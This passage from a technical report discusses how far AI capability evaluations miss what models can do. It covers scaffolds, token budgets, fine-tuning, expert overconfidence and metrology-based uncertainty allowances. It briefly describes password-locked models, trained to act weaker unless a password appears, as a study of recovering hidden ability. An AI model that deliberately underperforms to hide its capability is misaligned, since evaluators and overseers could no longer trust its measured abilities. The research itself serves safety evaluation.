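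A standard deviation between scaffolds is close to what a Type A evaluation needs. An evaluator could use that figure directly if the new case were another swap between mature coding scaffolds, but it covers only working scaffolds that people had already built.

### When the first scaffold did not suit the model

Some scaffold swaps have produced much larger differences. In Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of the larger task set in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a long response hit the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit appeared to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. OpenCode had the largest deficit of any scaffold, but it also had the largest lead, beating mini-SWE-agent by 14 points (90% interval 7 to 23) with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash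 on the 45 hardest tasks.

On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in the Claude Code scaffold but 0.698 in Codex, which a rival company built for its own models. GLM-5.1's score varied by no more than 0.009 across scaffolds.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects more cases. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold designed for software repair and 34% in a generalist one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Liu and Han also cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, an even wider gap that had little to do with the scaffold's design.

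The ARC-AGI-3 results belong with these cases. ARC Prize published Astra's best scores on the same day: 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter, at different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the adapter added 36 points at the maximum setting and 81 points at "low". On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) with the adapter. ARC Prize gives no uncertainty intervals, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. According to OpenAI, the similar changes that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score also cut its output tokens to a sixth.

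In most of these cases, the weaker scaffold discarded something the model needed or presented the task in a form the model handled badly. Testers can often find such faults by reading failed runs, as METR's guidelines recommend, and then fix them instead of estimating their effect. But testers may not recognize a fault when the scaffold is working as designed. The Standard harness worked as ARC Prize had designed it, and the missing memory became obvious mainly to the company that had trained the model to rely on it.

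Small samples can make a scaffold effect look larger or more certain than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. The noise from a single trial was 0.133, or two tasks.

### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

A tester also decides how many tokens a model may use before the test stops. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI researchers, tested six models with much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, using one simple scaffold throughout. The gains below are averages over the models, and the figure after ± appears to show how much the models differed.

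| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
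| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the budgets used in published tests, which are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

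AISI found the largest effect in cyber security. It estimated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter measure than the 50% time horizon. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, this horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's joint study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled.

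At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which a criminal could easily afford. An evaluator can afford it too, even if many tasks and repeats push up the total, so there is little reason to estimate the shortfall from small token budgets by judgment instead of measuring it. AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how performance changes across them.

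Larger token budgets do not help everywhere. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and its time horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, barely changed. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer. From the first submission to the best cumulative result, scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and between 10.4 and 14.4 on the other three benchmarks. Telling the model whether each answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. A model received credit if any of its answers was correct, so part of the gain comes from having more guesses. Whether to include that gain depends on whether the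 actor can tell which answer is right. Someone attacking a computer can see which attempt worked, but someone with ten plausible answers to a scientific question may not know which to trust.

### Fine-tuning by developers

Outsiders can rarely fine-tune the strongest models without restrictions, so the best evidence on determined fine-tuning comes from a developer. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) specify the assumed attacker unusually well, as someone who has technical expertise, a strong training set-up and computation worth millions of dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

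The additional training substantially improved gpt-oss's scores on many of the biology tests. Part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer, which METR would count as fixing a spurious failure, and part came from greater ability. On average the trained model did no better than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. Having many copies of the model answer and taking the most common answer did not help. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the threshold even after this training.

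OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. Wallace and colleagues also did not fine-tune the other companies' open models in the comparison, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. But few evaluators have OpenAI's training methods, and an independent team with fewer resources would probably have found a smaller gain.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, from 2024, describes models trained to act like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Because the researchers had created the shortfall, they knew its true size. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full ability without the password. Training with only a grade for each attempt often worked too, but the researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable where nobody can supply good demonstrations, for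 example because the model is more capable than the people demonstrating. An ability that someone has recently locked may also be easier to recover than one nobody has ever elicited.

### The gains by type

The studies use different units, so the figures below do not form a single scale.

| What changed | Model and tasks | Measured gain | Interval or noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's post-training (METR) | GPT-4, 195 agent tasks | 26 points | 5 ± 2% to 30 ± 6% |
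| Better scaffold, tools and reward model (METR) | June 2023 GPT-4, same tasks | 8 points | Not significant |
| Tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning (Davidson and colleagues) | Models up to 2023 | Mostly 5 to more than 20 times the training compute | None, mostly lower bounds |
| Commercial scaffold for METR's own (METR) | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | No detectable gain in time horizon | Ahead in 50.7% and 14.5% of resamples |
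| One production scaffold for another (Liu and Han) | Seven models, software repair | Usually within 5 points, exceptions of 8 to 14 | 90% interval for the largest: 7 to 23 |
| Memory suited to the model (ARC Prize, OpenAI) | Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 25 to 37 points, a factor of 1.6 to 2.9 | None given |
| Larger token budget (McFadyen and colleagues) | Six models, five benchmarks | 0.3 to 11.9 points | ± 0.3 to ± 11.0 |
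| Larger token budget (AISI) | Best models, cyber tasks | 80% time horizon about seven times longer | Approximate |
| Repeated submissions (McFadyen and colleagues) | Six models, five benchmarks | 6 to 17 points | Varies with feedback |
| Determined fine-tuning by the developer (Wallace and colleagues) | gpt-oss, biology tests | Substantial on many tests, but no better than o3 on average | Varies by test |

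### Has reinforcement learning shrunk the shortfall?

Since late 2024, developers have trained models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Some researchers think this has used up most of the easy gains. Training a model on many long tasks with tools teaches it to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, which scaffolds previously had to enforce. METR's 2024 result pointed this way, as OpenAI's training added 26 points and METR's scaffolding added 8. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements from fine-tuning gpt-oss, because it had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

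On software-repair tasks, the choice of scaffold appears to matter less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores that range across scaffolds from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best scaffolds built by outside developers with a minimal one. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and it showed signs of narrowing in AISI's later tests.

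The gap narrows partly because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best scaffold removed 30% of the failures that its worst one left, while Opus's best removed 16%. Measured this way, the gap narrows by about half instead of by more than three-quarters. The Opus range also mixes two models, so the scaffolds account for only part of it. AISI says it can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful, the benchmark has run out of hard tasks, or scaffold builders have not yet caught up with the newest models.

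AISI found that newer models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did. Its estimate of progress in cyber time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the old budget may therefore miss more capability with each new model.

Reinforcement learning may also make a model depend more on the conditions of its training. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning from one step to the next, which the original ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. Reinforcement learning has probably reduced the shortfall for tasks and scaffolds that resemble the training, and left it unchanged or increased it elsewhere. The small effects of swapping scaffolds were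 found mainly in coding, where developers have put the most effort into training and commercial scaffolds are most mature.

Another, simpler reason to doubt that the gains have run out is that developers now replace their best models every few months, so nobody spends years finding out what one of them can do. A study that finds no gain after a few weeks of work may have been too short to find one.

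### Which past gains resemble the next one?

Before using any of these figures, the expert has to decide which past cases are similar enough to the new one, which is known as the reference-class problem. Any new test belongs to many groups, such as tests of recent models, tests of cyber skills or tests with small budgets, and each group suggests different bounds.

A past gain can be a misleading guide even to a very similar case. By August 2026, an expert could have known that retaining the model's reasoning and summarising old material had multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by 2.9. A month later, a similar change multiplied Astra's best score by only 1.6, because a starting score of 62.7% left no room for more. Astra still gained more points than Sol, 37 compared with 25, and the change closed nearly all of its gap to a perfect score but less than a third of Sol's. None of these measures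 gives the same gain for both models, although the developer, benchmark and mechanism were the same. The two comparisons used different sets of games, which may explain some of the difference.

Measured gains are usually a weaker guide to dangerous tasks, because most of them come from harmless ones. METR argues that developers have optimised less for dangerous tasks, which suggests that testing misses more capability there. Refusals suggest the same if the testers did not remove them. But some dangerous work offers little feedback and few good demonstrations, and both AISI's results and the password experiment suggest that elicitation works less well under those conditions. An expert estimating the gain on dangerous tasks may therefore need to adjust the figure for harmless tasks down rather than up. Cyber security is the easiest case, since evaluators have tested it directly and an attacker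 can usually tell whether an exploit works.

A different approach is to look at how well the model does tasks its developer trained it on, and assume that better elicitation could make it equally good at dangerous tasks that take people about as long. This gives a rough upper bound on dangerous capability without relying on past gains. It requires judging which tasks are comparable, though, and the time they take people is a weak guide to that.

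The gain from better elicitation depends as much on the quality of the first test as on the model or the subject. Suppose an expert looks at the scaffold comparisons and judges that better elicitation would multiply a time horizon by 1.2 to 1.8. Even 1.2 may be too high for a coding model that testers ran in a mature scaffold with a large budget. But AISI's sevenfold increase, for a cyber test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens, is far above the range. If the testers had already used 50 million tokens, the score would include that increase, and adjusting for it again would count it twice.

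Most of these studies also lasted only weeks or months and used existing methods. An expert who relied on METR's 8-point gain in mid-2024 had no comparable case for predicting the reasoning models that arrived later that year. An expert judging what someone could do with stolen weights and a year to work on them has much the same problem today, because no published study has followed a team that spent a year drawing out one current model's capabilities.

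## How often do experts' bounds turn out too narrow?

The rectangular rule, u = 0.58a, requires bounds that are practically certain to contain the value. For more than half a century, psychologists and risk analysts have tested people's bounds by asking for ranges on quantities with known answers and counting how many answers fell inside. Most groups, including experts, give ranges that are too narrow. The exceptions are mostly people whose work gives them quick feedback on many similar judgments.

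### The record outside AI

Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982) uses direct fractile assessment, in which a person gives values of an unknown quantity to match stated probabilities. The 25% value, for example, is the number that the person thinks the truth has a one in four chance of falling below. The truth should fall between the 25% and 75% values half the time, and between the 1% and 99% values 98% of the time.

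*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarises the typical results of this and related studies and gives a comparable figure for physical constants. The last column of the table follows from the miss rates if errors are normally distributed around the estimate.

| Range | Should miss | Did miss | True spread compared with stated spread |
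|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half, experts and lay people | 50% | 55–75% | 1.1 to 2.1 times |
| Middle 98%, experts and lay people | 2% | 20–45% | 1.8 to 3.1 times |
| 2.3 standard deviations either side, physical constants | 2% | 10–40% | 1.4 to 2.8 times |

People judge the middle of a distribution better than its ends. Their 98% ranges need a much larger correction than their 50% ranges. This is a problem for the rectangular rule, which uses only the ends.

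The physical constants are the closest parallel to a Type B evaluation. A physicist measuring the speed of light has to judge how large any undetected systematic error might be. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that, in the history of such measurements, the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They counted how often a new result differed from the old one by more than 2.3 of the old result's standard deviations. Error in the new result explains some of these large differences, but the new result was usually more precise. After many apparent discoveries were not confirmed, particle physicists now claim a discovery only when a result is at least five standard deviations from what they would expect if there were nothing new to find.

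Forecasts have a worse record than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe an analysis of nearly 400 US Department of Energy projections of energy demand in 1990. Each projection had a low, a reference and a high value. The department did not state how likely the true value was to fall between the low and high values, so the analysts assumed a probability of about two in three. The curve they fitted to the errors implies that roughly 70% of the true values fell outside the range. The projections made in 1987 were generally more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so they were no better calibrated.

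That curve is a normal distribution whose true spread is the stated spread multiplied by an uncertain factor. In an ordinary normal distribution, 5% of results fall more than two stated standard deviations from the estimate. In the fitted curve, about 25% do for physical and environmental measurements, and almost 50% do for forecasts of population and energy use.

An elicitation allowance can resemble either kind of judgment. Estimating what a second team could get from a model this month with known methods is close to judging a systematic error in a measurement. But an estimate of what a thief could get from stolen weights in a year is a forecast of what other people will invent, so the energy projections are the better guide to how far off its bounds may be.

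### Who does better

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In the US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts for 1967–68, stated probabilities for the nearest forecast period differed from observed frequencies by only three percentage points on average. Forecasters make many similar predictions and soon learn whether it rained. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also cite physicians, whose estimates of patients' survival chances were reasonably well calibrated. Industrial hygienists estimated the mean and 90th percentile of workers' chemical exposure fairly well, but put the median much too high.

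Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, even though they had strong incentives to judge uncertainty accurately.

People who elicit AI models are more like the officials than the weather forecasters. They may learn within hours whether a new prompt works, but they seldom learn how much a whole evaluation missed. To find out, someone would have to test the same model again with better methods, and by the time those methods exist, most evaluators have moved on to its successor.

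### What false certainty costs

Suppose an expert says the true value is practically certain to lie within the bounds, but such bounds contain the true value less often than the expert claims. If the errors are normally distributed around the midpoint, the share of true values that fall within such bounds determines the correct standard uncertainty.

| Values inside the bounds | Correct u | Compared with 0.58a |
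|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.43a | 0.7 times |
| About 92% | 0.58a | The same |
| 80% | 0.78a | 1.4 times |
| 55% | 1.32a | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 1.48a | 2.6 times |

Bounds can therefore fail about one time in twelve before the rectangle's standard uncertainty, 0.58a, is too small. But the 98% ranges in the studies above contained the true value only 55 to 80% of the time, and bounds that fail half the time require a standard uncertainty 2.6 times as large.

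In the earlier example of a 50-minute time horizon and a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, the rectangular rule gave 75 minutes with a standard uncertainty of about 9. If such bounds hold only half the time, the standard uncertainty is about 22 minutes, and a coverage factor of 2 gives an interval from 30 to 120 minutes instead of 57 to 93. (The lower end again falls below the measured 50 minutes, because a symmetric distribution suits a gain poorly.)

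The effect on a decision can be even larger. If a developer has to add safeguards at a horizon of 100 minutes, the probability that the model's true horizon is above that threshold is zero under the rectangular distribution and about 13% under the wider normal distribution.

JCGM's guide adjusts for vague bounds by adding a second rectangle, and one 30% as wide as the first raises u by less than 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only mild doubt, equivalent to sliding the first rectangle up or down by at most 30% of its half-width without widening it. Only 7.5% of the probability then lies outside the original bounds, all of it within that 30%. The psychological studies found instead that people's ranges are too narrow to begin with. For u to reach 1.48a, the value for bounds that hold half the time, the second rectangle would have to be about 2.4 times as wide as the first.

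Overconfidence can also make useful testing seem worthless. In an example from Hammitt and Shlyakhter, someone chooses between an option that pays nothing and one that pays 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s. The second option is better unless θ exceeds 1. If s is greater than 1, knowing θ before choosing is worth s/4 + 1/(4s) − 1/2 on average, which is 0.33 when s is 3. An analyst who wrongly believes that s is 1 concludes that the information is worth nothing, because no value of θ they consider possible would change the choice.

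An evaluator with a threshold of 100 minutes and an expert's bounds of 60 to 90 would make the same mistake. The evaluator would see no point in a second elicitation effort, although only that effort could expose the error. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also construct a case in which overconfidence makes information look too valuable, but they expect overconfidence to have the opposite effect in many risk analysis problems.

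### Forecasts of gains in AI

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos published *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a rare attempt to forecast how much a fixed model will gain as elicitation methods improve. They wanted the forecast for assessing the risk of models whose weights have leaked or are already public.

They took techniques from papers published from 2020 to 2023 and judged how much each would improve performance on an "average task", measured as a multiplier on training compute. For example, a web-browsing tool improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 15 on one question-answering test and by more than 220 on another. They estimated a multiplier of 20 for question answering, then lowered it to 8 for the average task because the tool helps less with other work. They then judged how much the techniques overlap and calculated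 how their combined gain had grown over time.

The forecasters' central estimate was a tenfold gain each year. It depends heavily on a constant for how well different types of technique combine, which they set at 0.6 partly by intuition. Values from 0.3 to 0.8, which they considered defensible, give annual gains from about fourfold to fortyfold. That range comes from varying only one assumption, so an evaluator who treated its ends as practically certain bounds would claim more than the forecasters did. They wrote that they "do not want readers to take this number too seriously".

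One of their own results surprised them. They had expected LATS, a scaffold in which a model hands sub-tasks to copies of itself and learns from mistakes, to make an older scaffold called ReAct redundant. But on a test of multi-step questions, they estimated gains of about 400 for LATS alone, 4 for ReAct alone, and about 1,850 for the two together, more than four times the gain from LATS alone.

Other judgments could have been too high. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was more than 9 in one paper but about 1.5 on several tasks in a later one, and the forecasters chose 3. They warn that researchers tend to publish results on the tests where a technique works best. They also did not hold elicitation compute constant, which inflates the trend, though they thought that techniques missing from their list would roughly cancel this out. They expected diminishing returns on any one model, and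 no amount of elicitation is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

Nobody can score this forecast the way Henrion and Fischhoff scored physicists, because the forecast assigns no probability to any range and no test measures the average task. The forecasters recommended experiments that keep the model fixed and measure performance directly.

Estimates of related trends differ just as widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year in 2023–2025, including gains from post-training. The standard earlier estimate, which covers 2012–2023 and mainly pre-training, was a factor of about 3. Both could be right, since they cover different years and kinds of progress, but an expert who had used the older figure as an upper bound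 on the newer quantity would have been far too low. Both estimates compare successive models, so neither measures what better elicitation adds to a single model.

In an online discussion of METR's tests of OpenAI's o1, a METR staff member estimated, as a rule of thumb, that about half of the failures METR classes as spurious can be fixed with a little effort. The staff member explained that METR's criteria for "spurious" are broad and include problems that small changes to the scaffold would not easily solve. According to the discussion, 70% of o1's failures were spurious, so about 35% of all its failures could be fixed with a little effort.

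For a model that passes 40% of its tasks, that would mean a corrected score of about 61%. If the fixable share were between 30% and 70% instead of half, the corrected score would be between 53% and 69%. These corrected scores may be too high, because a model that gets past one obstacle can fail at the next. The rule comes from experience with earlier models, and METR has not published a count of how many of these failures its staff later fixed.

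Experts have erred in both directions when forecasting AI performance more generally. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI specialists and skilled generalist forecasters both thought it unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. For a 2025 METR trial with experienced software developers, economists and machine-learning specialists predicted that AI tools would shorten tasks by nearly 40%, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools. Neither case concerns bounds on an elicitation gain, but together they suggest that wider ranges would be safer and that raising every expert's estimate would be a mistake.

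### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask experts for a range that has an even chance of containing the gain before asking for the outer bounds. People get even-odds ranges less badly wrong, and the evaluator can convert them with u = 1.48a. Based on the record above, u would still need to be multiplied by 1.1 to 2.1.

The wording of the question matters too. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, considers an expert who gives 40 as the most likely value, 20 as the lowest and 80 as the highest. A triangle drawn through these points makes the value twice as likely to be above 40 as below it. (Kantor writes three times, but the areas give twice.) Yet the same expert might well also say 40 if asked for a value with even odds on either side. Kantor therefore asks for the median directly, along with the low and high values. He then asks whether the expert gave the far limit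 only to include every possibility or thinks the value could really be there, and he widens the distribution in the second case.

Psychologists have tested other ways of asking. A reader lists some of these studies in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog. In one, by Winman, Hansson and Juslin, people evaluate a range that someone else supplies instead of producing their own. The reader's impression of the research is that no mathematical fix works consistently, but some psychological ones may help a lot.

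Shlyakhter disagrees about the mathematics and, in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), recommends multiplying stated uncertainties by default factors taken from past errors in the same field. Such a factor corrects a measured bias, so it is not the kind of safety margin that JCGM rejects. Nobody has compiled the past errors needed to calculate one for elicitation.

Training with feedback has a modest effect. In a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, undergraduates judged whether personality profiles belonged to psychiatric or medical patients. They were right 68% of the time but 78% confident on average. After regular feedback on their calibration, their confidence fell to 74% and their accuracy stayed the same. Later training for intelligence analysts also made them generally less confident, but no better at telling which of their judgments were sound. A general loss of confidence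 would still help an expert whose bounds are too narrow.

An evaluator can test a particular expert with seed questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers that the evaluator knows but the expert does not. Seed questions about elicitation could use older models that were later retested with stronger methods. The evaluator would show the expert the original score, the scaffold and the budget, and ask for a range for the later score. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would have made a good question before OpenAI published it.

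Ten seed questions are enough to detect gross overconfidence. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges and passes if at least eight of the ten contain the answer. If the questions are independent, a well-calibrated expert passes 93% of the time, and one whose ranges contain the answer only half the time passes about 5% of the time. But an expert whose ranges contain the answer 70% of the time still passes 38% of the time, so detecting moderate overconfidence takes more questions. Ten questions about the same model or scaffold would also provide less information than ten independent ones.

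Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that weights the experts on a panel by how well they do on seed questions, whose answers can be checked. Experts give low, middle and high quantiles for every question. They get more weight for ranges that contain about the right share of the answers and for narrow ranges, but narrowness cannot make up for poor calibration. In the panels that Cooke and his colleagues have collected, most experts are poorly calibrated, although many panels include someone who does well. The method works only if skill on the seed questions carries over to the real one. An expert who is good at predicting gains from a new coding scaffold may be no better than others at predicting what six months of fine-tuning would add.

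The statistician Anthony O'Hagan has urged metrologists to use this research when they make Type B evaluations. He recommends a structured interview that produces a full probability distribution and records the expert's reasons, instead of a quick pair of limits.

Only some of these remedies are in use for AI. Forecasting tournaments on AI progress already ask for medians and other quantiles. As of October 2026, no evaluator appears to have published seed questions, performance weights or a correction factor for judgments about missed capability. An evaluator could begin collecting seed questions by asking its experts for a range for the new score whenever a second team is about to retest a model. The experts would have to answer before the score is out, because a seed question only works if they don't know the answer.

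## Which distribution suits a gain that can only raise capability?

Most of the GUM's formulas assume a symmetric error, but better elicitation can only raise the estimate. An actor who has everything the testers had can go back to the testers' scaffold if a new one lowers the score, so the gain cannot be negative. The distribution for the gain therefore starts at zero, and its average is above zero.

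### Correcting the score first

JCGM assumes in clause 3.2.4 that a laboratory has corrected its result for every significant systematic effect it knows about. Some laboratories instead leave the result uncorrected and widen its uncertainty, which JCGM says "should be avoided".

Clause F.2.4.5 covers cases where individual corrections cost too much. A laboratory may want to give one uncertainty for a temperature sensor's whole range, although the sensor's known error varies with temperature. Some laboratories add the largest known error to the largest uncertainty. JCGM instead recommends applying the average correction to every reading. The standard uncertainty then includes both the scatter of the individual corrections around that average and the uncertainty of those corrections.

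An evaluator who wants one allowance for tasks of many lengths could do the same. Suppose the judged gain rises steadily from 4 points on the shortest tasks to 16 on the longest, and each figure has a standard uncertainty of 5 points. The average correction is 10 points, and the corrections have a standard deviation of 12/√12, or 3.5 points. The allowance therefore has a standard uncertainty of √(3.5² + 5²), or 6.1 points. The evaluator would also have to state that the allowance is an average over all lengths, because it overcorrects the short tasks and undercorrects the long ones.

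NIST's *Standard deviations from assumed distributions* gives formulas for converting a worst-case bias to a standard deviation, all of which centre the distribution on zero. An evaluator who used them for a gain of up to 20 points would get a range from −20 to +20, and the negative half implies that the model can do less than it just did in testing.

### One gain, five distributions

Suppose a model scores 30% and an expert judges that better scaffolding would add between 0 and 20 points. The table shows the result for five distributions, ignoring variation between runs. The last column uses an upper bound of 40 points instead.

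| Assumed distribution of the gain | Correction | u | Estimate plus 2u | The same, upper bound doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 0 to 20 | +10 | 5.8 | 51.5% | 73.1% |
| Symmetric triangle, 0 to 20 | +10 | 4.1 | 48.2% | 66.3% |
| Normal, bounds at three standard deviations | +10 | 3.3 | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Triangle peaking at zero gain | +6.7 | 4.7 | 46.1% | 62.2% |
| Rectangle, −20 to +20, no correction | 0 | 11.5 | 53.1% | 76.2% |

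The triangle that peaks at zero has a mean of 20/3 points, a third of the way along the range, and a standard deviation of 20/√18 points. It would suit a test in which the testers had already used a mature scaffold and a large budget. Most differences in Liu and Han's comparisons of coding scaffolds were small, which roughly matches this shape. When a test has a small token budget, there is good reason to expect a gain well above zero, so the triangle would not suit it.

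Switching among the four corrected distributions changes the upper figure by about 5 points, while doubling the upper bound changes it by 16 to 22 points. Experts' bounds are often much too narrow, so an evaluator with limited time should spend most of it on the upper bound.

The distribution's shape matters more if the decision depends on the probability of crossing a threshold. If the threshold is a score of 45%, the model crosses it when the gain exceeds 15 points. That probability is 25% for the rectangle, 12.5% for the symmetric triangle, and between 6% and 7% for the other two corrected distributions. With the bound at 40 points, the four probabilities range from 39% to 77%, so the bound still has the larger effect.

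The uncorrected rectangle gives only a 12.5% probability of crossing the 45% threshold, half as much as the corrected rectangle, because half of its probability lies below the measured score. With the bound doubled, its interval would run from −16% to 76%. It still looks like the most cautious choice to a decision-maker who uses the upper figure, which is the highest in the table. But for one who uses the probability of crossing the threshold, widening the uncertainty instead of correcting the score can make a dangerous model look safer.

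As in the earlier time-horizon example, a coverage factor of 2 can produce an interval that extends past the expert's bounds. For the corrected rectangle, the upper end is 51.5%, above the expert's maximum of 50%. A factor of 1.65 lowers it to 49.5%. For the triangle that peaks at zero, a factor of 2 puts the lower end at 27.2%, below the score the model has already achieved.

JCGM considers a symmetric interval convenient unless errors in one direction have worse consequences than errors in the other. That exception applies here because underestimating a dangerous capability usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. The alternative is an interval with equal probability above and below it, which requires the whole distribution, not just the estimate and u. ISO/IEC (2008), a supplement to the GUM, describes how to calculate this interval by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer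 draws many values from each input's distribution, calculates the result for every draw and takes the interval from those results.

The supplement also allows the shortest interval that contains the required probability. For the triangle that peaks at zero, the shortest 95% interval runs from 30% to 45.5%. It starts at the measured score, so it is probably the easiest of these intervals to explain to a decision-maker.

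### When the best estimate is off-centre

An expert may give bounds of 0 and 20 points but expect a gain of only about 5. Clause 4.3.8 of the GUM covers this case. A rectangular distribution no longer fits, because its mean would be 10 points, and the expert may not know enough to choose another shape. The GUM's simplest approximation keeps the expert's best estimate and uses the standard deviation of a rectangular distribution over the whole range. In a variant of the GUM's copper example, the best estimate is still 16.52 × 10⁻⁶ per degree, but the bounds are 16.40 and 16.92 in the same units. Dividing the width of 0.52 by √12 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.15.

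JCGM mentions two other options in notes to this clause. One is to move the best estimate to the midpoint of the bounds, which would change the copper figure to 16.66. The other is to use the maximum-entropy distribution, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond the bounds and the average. It falls off exponentially from the bound nearer the best estimate.

For a measured score of 30% and an expected gain of 5 points, the simple approximation gives a standard uncertainty of 5.8 points and an upper figure of 46.5%. Maximum entropy reduces these to 4.4 points and 43.8%. Moving the estimate to the midpoint doubles the correction to 10 points and gives an upper figure of 51.5%, the same as the ordinary rectangle. It also discards the expert's opinion that the gain is probably small, which is hard to justify if the expert had reasons for that opinion.

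*Trapezoidal and Triangular Distributions for Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty* (Kacker and Lawrence, 2007) describes a more flexible shape for correcting a bias. The trapezoid's sides can have different slopes, and rectangles and triangles are special cases of it. If an expert considers all gains from 0 to 5 points equally likely and larger gains steadily less likely up to 20, the trapezoid has a vertical left side, a flat top from 0 to 5 and a long slope on the right. Its average is 7.0 points and its standard deviation is 4.7, so the upper figure is 46.3%. The triangle that peaks at zero gives almost the same result, so the extra detail makes little difference in this case.

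D'Agostini and Raso (2000), in *Uncertainties due to imperfect knowledge of systematic effects*, warn particle physicists that averaging the two sides of an uneven range can bias the result itself. In their example, a quantity has a value of 1.00, and varying three uncertain parameters lowers it more than it raises it. The parameter with the largest effect shifts the value by +0.104 or −0.156. Physicists often average such pairs and keep 1.00 as the best estimate. D'Agostini and Raso expect the averaged uncertainty to be about right in most practical cases, but the best estimate to be wrong. A second-order approximation gives a best estimate of about 0.93.

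The same mistake is easy to make with elicitation, because an expert may say that the most likely gain is zero. JCGM describes a similar case, in which a laboratory measures the height of a column of liquid with a device that may lean slightly. A lean in any direction makes the reading too long. The most probable correction is zero, but the average correction is not, because the errors all have the same sign and cannot cancel out. In the table above, the triangle that peaks at zero still requires a correction of 6.7 points.

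### Flat on which scale?

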